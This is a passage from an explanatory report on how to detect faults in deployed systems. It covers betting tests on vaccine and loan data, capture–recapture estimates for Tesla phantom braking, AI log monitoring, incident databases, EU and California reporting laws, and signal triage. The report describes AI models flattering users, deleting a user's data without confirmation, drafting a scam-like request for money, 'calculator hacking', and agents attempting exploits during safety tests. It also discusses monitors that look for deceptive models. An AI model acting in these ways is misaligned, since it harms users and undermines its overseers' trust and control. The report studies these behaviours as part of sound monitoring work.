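Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the 2021 reports in the order they arrived. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March. With the stricter β = 3, it flagged this group after 80 reports, on 5 April. Later research confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

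On 8 May, after 241 reports, the test also flagged boys aged 12–17. Regulators had not yet authorised the vaccine for most of that age group. If an analyst counts people who couldn't yet have the vaccine towards a group's share of the population, the test will take longer to flag that group.

These dates are encouraging, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In early 2021, someone would first have had to pick it out from all the other reactions, perhaps by using doctors' case studies. The researchers also had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated by multiplying separate figures for age and sex, because the vaccination data didn't combine them.

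Their second test used records of 183,000 people whom three large US mortgage lenders had turned down in 2019. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. No one had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them. In one simulation, 90% of the applicants with healthy finances reported their refusal and 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In another, they reversed these percentages, so that most reports came from people who hadn't suffered this harm.

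With β = 1.6, the betting test took an average of 4,157 reports to flag its first group under the favourable reporting pattern, and the flagged groups had an average relative risk of 1.82. Under the reversed pattern, it flagged its first group sooner, after an average of 1,688 reports, but the average relative risk was slightly lower, at 1.71.

A quicker test, whose guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports, did much worse under the reversed pattern. It raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups had an average relative risk of 1.05, which is almost no extra harm. This can happen because the tests guarantee only that a flagged group is over-represented among reports. Under the reversed pattern, one group filed 2.7 times the average number of reports per genuine harm, so a β of 1.6 guaranteed only a relative risk of at least 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6.

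Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a small β and raising it, which their method allows without extra false alarms. That suits a company that wants an early warning and then a better idea of how serious the difference is. But no β above 1 would reveal a fault that affects every group equally, because each group's share of reports would match its share of trips.

### Estimating what neither file contains

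*Capture–recapture* estimates a total without a comparison group. Ecologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching another batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Two files of reports can take the place of the two catches.

In the phantom-braking case, Tesla's file of 25,731 reports included 1,013 of NHTSA's 1,182, or 85.7%. If the files were independent, Tesla's would also contain about 85.7% of all events:

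total ≈ (25,731 × 1,182) / 1,013 ≈ 30,000

The two files together held 25,900 different reports, so this would leave only about 4,100 events that neither file recorded. Tesla's file would also have recorded six out of every seven events, which is hard to believe when drivers could usually override the slowdown by pressing the accelerator.

The estimate is probably much too low because the files weren't independent. NHTSA had sent Tesla copies of 758 complaints in May 2022. Suppose Tesla added them all to its file and they account for 758 of the 1,013 matches. The other 424 NHTSA complaints would then have 255 matches, so Tesla's own channels would have caught only about 60% of them. Removing the complaints that Tesla had only because NHTSA sent them raises the estimated total to about 42,000.

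Even without any copying, the two files would probably overlap too much because the same events prompt people to complain to both. Imagine 100,000 slowdowns, of which 10,000 are frightening. Drivers report half of the frightening ones to the manufacturer and a tenth to the regulator. They report 5% of the mild ones to the manufacturer and 0.1% to the regulator. The two choices are otherwise independent:

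| | Events | To manufacturer | To regulator | To both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Mild | 90,000 | 4,500 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,500 | 1,090 | 504.5 |

Capture–recapture gives 9,500 × 1,090/504.5, or about 20,500 events, roughly a fifth of the true number. The overlap consists almost entirely of frightening events, so the calculation largely misses the mild ones. More generally, if the overlap is *k* times as large as it would be if the files were independent, the estimate is too low by a factor of *k*. If *k* were 10, Tesla's 30,000 would become 300,000, and nothing in the two files rules that out.

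Other errors could make the estimate too high. An owner who has complained to Tesla may feel no need to write to NHTSA as well, which would reduce the overlap. Tesla's file could also contain several reports of one incident. But a single complaint to NHTSA could describe many incidents, as when the Pennsylvania owner reported several slowdowns on each of three road trips. So 30,000 is not a safe minimum for the number of times the cars braked for no reason.

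A third file of complaints would help a little, because analysts could estimate some of the dependence between the files. But it would still miss drivers who never complain to anyone. A random sample of drives would include them, and if the cars record their own braking, the data on slowdowns doesn't depend on drivers choosing to report them.

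## Does automatic monitoring find faults before users do?

A company's own logs don't depend on how often users report faults. They include trips and conversations that nobody complained about, so the company can divide the number of faults by the number of chances for one to occur. They can also show which software version and settings were in use. But logs don't label faults, so someone has to define what to look for or find a way to search without a definition.

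Monitoring can catch a fault very quickly once the fault has been defined. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of AI agents for problems such as destructive changes the user didn't ask for. The system can stop a conversation before the user notices anything. OpenAI warns that a flag only means the actions need review, and that the system can miss problems.

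Some faults are easy to define but hard to search for. When a chatbot silently ignores half of an instruction, its answer contains no telltale word like "goblin". A person or an AI model has to compare the request with the answer to find the fault. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a test of search tools, includes faults of this kind because they are hard to search for.

### Searching for conversations that turn sour

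OpenAI has also tried searching for faults that nobody has named. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company had reasoning models review past ChatGPT conversations, only from users whose settings allowed it. The models looked for conversations where the user's mood got worse, assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and quoted the evidence. AI models then grouped the diagnoses to show which problems recurred.

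Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's Model Spec. That makes them a better place to look than a random sample, but most breaches could still be elsewhere. Suppose the mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 2% of those contain a breach, compared with 1% of the rest. Searching only those 5,000 would cover 100 breaches and miss 950.

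The link also doesn't prove that the faults upset the users, because upset users can cause faults too. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was flattering in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back, and in 9% of the others. Anthropic thinks pressure from the user makes flattery more likely. A search based on mood would find both kinds of fault, but a judge could easily mistake a fault caused by the user's mood for one that upset the user.

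In one of Sheahan's examples, the user's reaction revealed a fault that a judge might well have missed if it had seen only the code. A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking for confirmation or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and complained that all their data was gone.

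The judges also found faults that users apparently hadn't noticed. In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to help rewrite a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money but then wrote a polished request. The user was getting what they wanted and had little reason to complain. The search picked up the conversation only because the pleas for money sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The method can find a fault that the user missed, but only if the user's messages seem to show a worsening mood.

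OpenAI checked the method by comparing three models. The judges found that GPT-5's faults were more likely to involve tone than GPT-4o's, that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings matched release notes and social media posts, so the judges were detecting real differences. But users had already found these differences, and Sheahan doesn't describe a fault that the judges found before any user complained publicly.

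### How accurate are the judges?

OpenAI tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and ones that people had written to provoke failures. Each judge scored problems from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe), and OpenAI compared the scores with those of human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, on both severity scores and F1, which is higher when a judge finds more of the faults and raises fewer false alarms. Letting a judge think for longer also improved its severity scores, but by less than using a more capable model.

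Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, wasn't capable enough for this kind of audit. The ranking suggests that newer models will do even better. However, the test is weaker evidence of how well any judge would do in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately included more faults than real traffic contains.

The share of a judge's flags that are correct depends on how common faults are. Suppose a judge flags 90% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a test of 1,000 conversations, half of them faulty, it raises 450 correct flags and 25 false ones, so 95% of its flags are correct. If only one in 1,000 real conversations is faulty, it raises 900 correct flags and 49,950 false ones per million conversations, so fewer than 2% are correct.

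Grouping the flags helps because a shared fault produces many similar diagnoses, while random errors should be scattered. But judges also make consistent mistakes, and those form groups too.

GPT-5 also wrote some of the answers in the test, and a model may miss faults like its own. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, raise a similar worry about a later comparison of 15 models from four companies, in which an OpenAI model was the judge. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the ranking, but this is only partly reassuring because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

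### What a follow-up message gives away

Searching by mood assumes that users' next messages show what they thought of the last answer. Recent research supports this only in part.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Google's study of Cider Chat, an AI model rated the mood of each message that followed an answer. It found a positive or negative mood in about 8% of all turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Human readers checked 50 messages per category and agreed with the model on 85% of those it called negative, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. At first the model consistently mistook pasted error messages for signs of an angry user, so the researchers had to separate the user's own words from the pasted text.

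In about a third of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no reaction to rate. A programmer who got a bad answer and gave up would leave the same record as one who got a good answer and went back to work. Users can also be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with code that contains a subtle bug, so their mood doesn't reliably show whether the answer was correct.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used a broader definition of feedback that included rephrased requests, corrections and requests for missing information. They labelled about 100 public conversations by hand and found such feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of users' later messages. But GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of this feedback when given whole conversations. A newer model would probably do better.

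Praise was less common and sometimes misleading. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise models for answering improper requests, and that some used praise to encourage a model to do something harmful. A company that counted praise as success would miss these faults or even reward them, as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped reward flattery.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, had a better standard for comparison because the users had marked which of ChatGPT's answers dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came just after such an answer. The researchers had several methods rank the messages by how likely they were to show dissatisfaction, and scored each method by its average share of correct picks at different cut-offs. Ranking at random would score 17.8%. The best method that read only the user's message scored 33%, and GPT-5.1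 scored 26%.

A small model that used only ChatGPT's answer scored 32%, so the user's reaction added very little in that comparison. Seeing how the user's style had changed helped more. Adding the previous message raised one method's score from 20% to 33%. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop and then replied "SHORTER", which could be an ordinary instruction on its own but looks more like impatience after a longer request.

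Such weak signals can still help a company choose which of a million conversations to read. They are much less useful for measuring how often a fault occurs, because most dissatisfied users don't clearly show that they are dissatisfied.

### Summaries of conversations that nobody reads

Companies also have to respect users' privacy. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

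1. An AI model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and puts similar ones into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster.
4. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information.

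In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad topic 94% of the time. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to do it often.

Clio can also expose gaps in monitoring that relies on fixed definitions. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, and looked for clusters where its ratings disagreed with Anthropic's safety filters. The filters had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They had also consistently flagged harmless discussions of combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, the kind of mistake that forms its own cluster.

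Clio discards small clusters to protect privacy, which also hides rare faults. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts.

Stronger privacy would make rare faults even harder to find. *Urania* (2025) criticises Clio's privacy protections as heuristic, meaning they offer no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from such a system. *Urania* instead proposes differential privacy, which strictly limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. This also limits how much a fault that appears in only a few conversations can affect that result.

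### Faults that users like

Log analysis has the clearest advantage over complaints when a fault pleases the people it affects. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that they were being persecuted. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

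Users gave the moderate and severe cases more thumbs-up ratings than average. In about 50 cases, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and most still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation. A search for worsening moods could easily miss these cases. Anthropic found that users' mood typically improves during conversations where they seek advice or support. That may often mean Claude helped, but flattery could also improve their mood.

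Anthropic therefore searched for flattery directly. It took a million conversations from March and April 2026, picked out about 38,000 in which people wanted personal guidance, and had a model check whether Claude was willing to disagree with them. Anthropic found flattery in 9% of these guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the subject of 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the flattery.

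Monitoring measured how common the fault was in Claude, and ordinary complaints could hardly have produced these figures. But Anthropic already knew what to look for, because users had made the fault famous a year earlier when they complained about ChatGPT.

### Replaying real conversations before release

A company can find some faults before any user encounters them by testing a new model on old conversations. Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then ran an automated audit of those replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The audit would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one fairly common fault, and they ran the audit in retrospect.

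Their data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out temporary chats, business customers, the coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The test would therefore miss a fault that appears only when someone uploads a spreadsheet.

The method was good at predicting large changes. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare after a release, the method had predicted the direction 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as it had been in the previous model, because many faults did stay about as common.

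Replaying the work of a coding agent is harder, because the new model might delete real files or send real messages. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the agent's tool responses, using copies of the original code and records of earlier responses. A third model, asked to tell the simulated work from the real work, mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

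Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test. Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed to in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates of how often OpenAI's models misbehaved were typically within a factor of three of the real rates, and they found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. But errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with tools and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. A test of this size can also easily miss faults that occur in far fewer than 0.003% of conversations, by the rule of three.

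User reports can make such tests more demanding. Anthropic selected conversations, submitted through its feedback button, in which older models had flattered the user, and had new models continue them. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6. The test doesn't measure how often either model flatters people in ordinary use, because the selected conversations already contained flattery.

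### Event triggers in cars

A robotaxi's sensors record far more than people could review, so field monitoring relies on *event triggers*, which are rules for saving or flagging part of a recording. Hard braking, a swerve, a collision or a call for remote help might activate a trigger.

A trigger's threshold partly determines which faults it misses. The slowdowns in the Tesla phantom-braking case ranged from about 1.5 to 8.9 metres per second squared. A trigger set at 4 would catch the most violent but miss the gentlest. A trigger set at 1 would catch them all, but also many ordinary stops at traffic lights.

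A car can also break a traffic rule without any sudden movement. If it slows for a school bus, waits briefly and drives smoothly past the stop arm, it may not set off any of these triggers. Waymo's monitoring recorded such an event on 22 September 2025, but the company only later identified it as the first known case of its school-bus fault.

If an automatic trigger for passing a school bus's extended stop arm relies on the same software that drives the car, both can fail at once. A car that doesn't recognise the stop arm will record that it passed a parked vehicle. Similarly, in January 2026 a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car that a bus had no active signals, and any monitor that relied on that answer would have recorded a legal manoeuvre.

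A company needs an independent check to catch these silent violations. It could run saved recordings through a slower, more accurate model, or compare the car's route with the times and places of school-bus stops. It could also have people review a random sample of ordinary driving, though this works only for common faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 miles and reviewers watch 1,000 miles a week, they will see it about once every two years. Austin's bus cameras were useful because they recorded every stop and didn't depend on Waymo's software.

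### Who can check the results?

Outsiders usually have to trust what a company reports about its own logs. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told Guo in an interview for *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate" such reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which collects and analyses real conversations for the public.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations and excluded business customers. The groups could publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but they saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tested their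 questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

Monitoring and the three main kinds of user report therefore have different weaknesses:

| Channel | Coverage | Delay | Detail | Bias | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-app feedback | Users who choose to respond (0.6% of turns in Cider Chat) | Minutes for one report, but often weeks for a pattern | Usually linked to the trip or conversation | Towards strong reactions, and towards praise for flattery | The company |
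| Public posts | Anyone who notices, including bystanders | A day for ChatGPT's flattery, months for its goblins | Often a video or screenshot, but seldom the settings or a full log | Towards funny, frightening or already famous faults | Anyone |
| Complaints to a regulator | Mostly vehicle owners who think a fault is dangerous | Months or years before the regulator acts | Model, year and a description, but often no software version | Towards frightening events and faults in the news | The regulator, the manufacturer and, for public records, anyone |
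| Automatic monitoring | Potentially all recorded use, though companies often exclude business or private traffic | Seconds for a fault with a definition, but no limit for one that nobody has thought of | The full log, including version and settings, if the company keeps it | Towards faults that the triggers or AI judges can recognise | The company and any outsiders it invites |

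## What do public incident databases and reporting laws add?

Outsiders rarely see a company's logs, but anyone can search a public database of AI incidents. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both depend mainly on press reports of harm. Laws in the EU and California require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Many shared faults that haven't hurt anyone fall outside both the databases and the laws, so some researchers want a separate way to report flaws directly to developers.

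### How entries get in

Volunteers supply AIID's material. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) count 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors submit an article they happened to read.

Human editors then decide where the article belongs. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an *incident* as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or something, or nearly did. Editors normally add a later lawsuit or recall to the existing incident. An *issue* is a possible harm that hasn't happened yet. A *variant* is a separate event involving the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. It is AIID's nearest equivalent to a recurring quirk.

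AIM is mostly automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the events that involve AI.
2. Language models sort these into incidents, where AI led to harm, hazards, where it plausibly could, and unrelated news. They then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
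3. A model writes a title and summary and labels the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
4. A model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them.

AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days. Later articles about the same event are likely to become a separate entry.

In spring 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents, and AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. AIID has grown quickly since. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incident numbers from May to July, ending at 1618, and by mid-November AIID's front page showed incident 1828. This growth could reflect more harm, wider use of AI, or more work by the volunteers and editors.

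### An entry about Waymo's school buses

OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny*, the AIM entry on Waymo's school-bus recall, retains the basic facts. Its summary names the company, describes cars failing to stop for school buses, and mentions federal investigations and recalls. The headlines below the summary add that the recall covered 3,067 cars and that Texas had recorded 19 violations.

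The summary doesn't mention the August software release, the mistaken prediction that a waiting car was blocking the bus, or the November hotfix. Waymo's recall report explained the cause on 10 December, but the articles in the entry start on 4 December. AIM writes its summary when it first adds an event, so the model probably had no account of the cause.

AIM nevertheless labelled the AI's task partly as object recognition, and one of its automatic notes lists a failure to detect the bus's stop signals as the cause. That may fit some of the Austin videos, but not the fault that led to Waymo's recall, which was that the cars moved off too soon. An engineer who relied on AIM's label could start by checking the wrong part of the software. AIM also lists the type of harm as physical injury, though none of the school-bus incidents behind the recall involved a collision.

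The entry mixes several other stories with this one. In one, a Waymo car drove a passenger into a police standoff. In another, a woman found a man hiding in the trunk of a Waymo. Other articles cover Waymo's ride numbers and Elon Musk's opinion of its chances against Tesla. AIM labelled several Chinese outlets' versions of the trunk story as incidents, because the car's AI had failed to detect the man. It labelled Mashable's version a hazard, because the AI hadn't malfunctioned.

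Readers can still use AIM's summary to find articles and follow those to better sources, but they will get a poor picture of what went wrong if they analyse only the labels.

### Duplicates, gaps and inconsistent labels

Mengesha and colleagues tested how well the two databases could track cases in which a chatbot encouraged a user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage them. In AIM they found 8 matching US entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. The raw entries rose nearly tenfold, but the separate cases were too few to show a trend.

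AIID had the opposite problem, because a single entry can cover thousands of events. The researchers' software found 2 matches for 2024 and estimated that they covered 2 cases. For 2025, it found 12 matches and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the 2025 cases came from two entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

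Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the true numbers from OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the number of bad responses rose while the rate almost halved. The figures are rough because the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT and attract similar conversations. When they allowed for uncertainty, they put the probability that use was rising while harm per conversation was falling at only 58.6%. Still, the databases captured a few cases of a problem that probably occurred millions of times.

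Events get lost before they reach a database, much as complaints get lost before they reach engineers. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters an event must pass, including whether anyone recognises AI's role and whether the event fits the database's definition. If each filter let through half the events that reached it, 1 in 64 would be recorded. A shocking chatbot answer that spreads in English is more likely to be recorded than a slow, hidden harm to people with little access to the press.

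People also disagree about how to label the incidents that databases do record. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two expert reviewers independently rated ten AIID incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on joint answers. After the researchers clarified its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched those answers at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This suggests that automatic labelling could be practical, but the reviewers' agreement was a low standard to meet, and ten incidents are too few to show how well the model would label the whole database.

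### Why most quirks don't qualify

Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors to exclude degraded performance and ordinary inconvenience unless there is evidence of meaningful consequences. A service failure doesn't qualify just because thousands of people report it. This is sensible for a database of harm, but it excludes most of the quirks that users found in chatbots. ChatGPT's goblins don't qualify. Complaints that Claude Code had become forgetful would count only if, for example, one of its mistakes had caused a serious loss.

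ChatGPT's flattery is harder to classify. The screenshot of it praising someone for coming off their medication shows a dangerous answer, but editors look for further evidence, such as a user who relied on the answer or suffered psychological injury. Without that, the screenshot would probably count as an issue at most. Reports about cars qualify more easily, because an unsafe manoeuvre or a blocked road can normally count as an incident even without a collision.

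AIID's rules for variants could help connect repeated faults, but editors can apply them only if they know that the incidents involved the same system and had similar causes, which press reports seldom establish. Editors record the product or model when they know it, but their standard fields don't include a software version. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so database users can't assume that two "ChatGPT" incidents involved the same policy.

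The AI Incident Database (AIID) also doesn't record how often people used each system, so its counts can't show which product is safer. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids part of this problem by comparing how 14 themes' shares of coverage change. These changes can show what the press is paying attention to, but one theme's share can fall because another theme gets more coverage.

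A lab can still use these databases to look for precedents. If one user reports that a coding agent deleted their files, an engineer can search for similar cases at other companies and learn what the agents had permission to do. The engineer would learn very little from finding no similar cases.

### What companies must report by law

Three sets of reporting rules matter most. The EU's AI Act has one set for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines to the second set. The third set, California's SB 53, covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

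| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code (models with systemic risk) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days after learning of the model's involvement; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure disruption |
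| SB 53 (frontier models) | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |

The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law, *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not investigate by altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for software because a hurried change can remove the evidence of a fault that engineers can't reproduce afterwards.

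But Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but sections 1 to 3 contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules take effect, Article 73 applies to few if any systems.

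Robotaxis will remain outside Article 73 even then. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products listed in Section B of its Annex I, which include motor vehicles, and Article 73 isn't one of them in the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Europe therefore leaves faults in driverless cars mainly to its vehicle rules, much as the US leaves them to NHTSA's crash reports and complaint file.

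The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but its threshold is much higher. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to harm, where "catastrophic" means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
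- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can be a quirk that hasn't hurt anyone.

### Would flattery or goblins count?

OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, before either duty applied. A company that did the same in the EU today wouldn't have to report the flattery itself, but it would have to report a case in which a user stopped taking medication with the model's encouragement and became seriously ill, if the model had probably contributed. The code explicitly includes serious harm to mental health, so some of the crises that the New York Times found among ChatGPT users might also count, depending on the evidence linking them to the model.

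The company would first have to learn of the harm, perhaps from a relative or a journalist. It would then have up to 15 days to report it, or 10 if the user had died. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering model four days after releasing it, so a report could easily have reached the authorities after the fix. The report could still have been useful, because the authorities could ask whether the restored version had the same problem.

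Flattery probably wouldn't count as a reportable incident under SB 53, even if one user died after following a chatbot's advice. The model wouldn't have deceived its developer or escaped the developer's control, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A habit of mentioning goblins wouldn't count under any of these rules, however many answers it affected.

Other users may never learn of a fault from the reports that companies file. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU doesn't require authorities to combine or publish these reports, and that California and New York, whose similar law takes effect in 2027, don't require public disclosure either. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents, but few users would be able to recognise one.

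### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI needs something like the system for reporting security holes in ordinary software. Under that system, an outside researcher can tell a company about a weakness privately and give it time to fix the problem before publishing. The proposal covers any behaviour that breaks an AI system's stated or implied policies, so people could report a flaw even if it hadn't harmed anyone. ChatGPT's flattery would have qualified, because OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it.

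One proposed standard form for reporting flaws has fields for the system and its version, when the flaw occurred, how to reproduce it, how severe and common it seems, and whom it could affect. Many complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026 gave engineers no conversation to examine, and this form would have improved them. But the company would have to attach details that users can't see, such as which server handled the request, as OpenAI did with its feedback command for Codex.

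Longpre and colleagues also want companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing systems in good faith. A company's terms of use may forbid what a researcher has to do, such as provoking a model into giving dangerous advice. To be covered, researchers would have to protect other people's data and avoid causing damage. The promise would matter less to an ordinary user who runs into a flaw by chance.

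Their third proposal is a central body that passes reports to every company whose system may have the same flaw. This would help with faults that come from common training methods. A report that ChatGPT flattered people was also a reason to test Claude, which turned out to flatter some users. Companies may hesitate to describe their failures to competitors, and a shared method for bypassing safeguards could help attackers if it leaked. A central body could limit who sees such details and for how long, but it would need the companies' trust.

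Disclosures under OpenAI's September 2026 early disclosure framework could alert other labs to problems, but the framework covers what OpenAI observes and doesn't give outsiders a new way to send in reports. The OECD is developing an open submission process for AIM, its AI incident monitor. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no government outside the EU, California and New York that required or even encouraged companies to report AI incidents.

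Even careful public reports can omit details another lab would need. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that AI agents had attempted exploits on its website during another firm's safety tests. According to the copy in the AI Incident Database, the firm said the agents were publicly available frontier models, but Epoch didn't name them because it hadn't verified which ones they were. This was fair to the developers, but any lab with a publicly available frontier model couldn't tell from the report whether its own model was involved.

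## How should a lab triage a weak anecdotal signal?

When a company first hears of a fault, it may have only one video, or three complaints about yesterday's release. It has to choose between waiting for more reports, investigating, switching off a feature and withdrawing the release. *Triage* means deciding which signals to investigate, how fast, and what to do in the meantime. Drug regulators have a written procedure for triage, and an AI lab could adopt most of it.

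### What drug regulators do with a signal

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) divides work on a signal into stages. The drug company or regulator that detects a signal first *validates* it by checking that the evidence justifies more work, without having to prove that the drug causes the reaction. Staff remove duplicates and compare the remaining cases with the number of patients who took the drug. They also ask whether the timing is consistent, whether a mechanism is plausible and whether something else could explain the cases.

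A specialist assigned to the drug, or a lead country, then has 30 days to decide whether the Agency's safety committee should examine the signal. If the committee wants a full assessment, drug companies normally get two months to supply data, and the committee takes two more months to assess it. The committee may then call for a new warning, a further study or an inspection, or decide that no action is needed for now.

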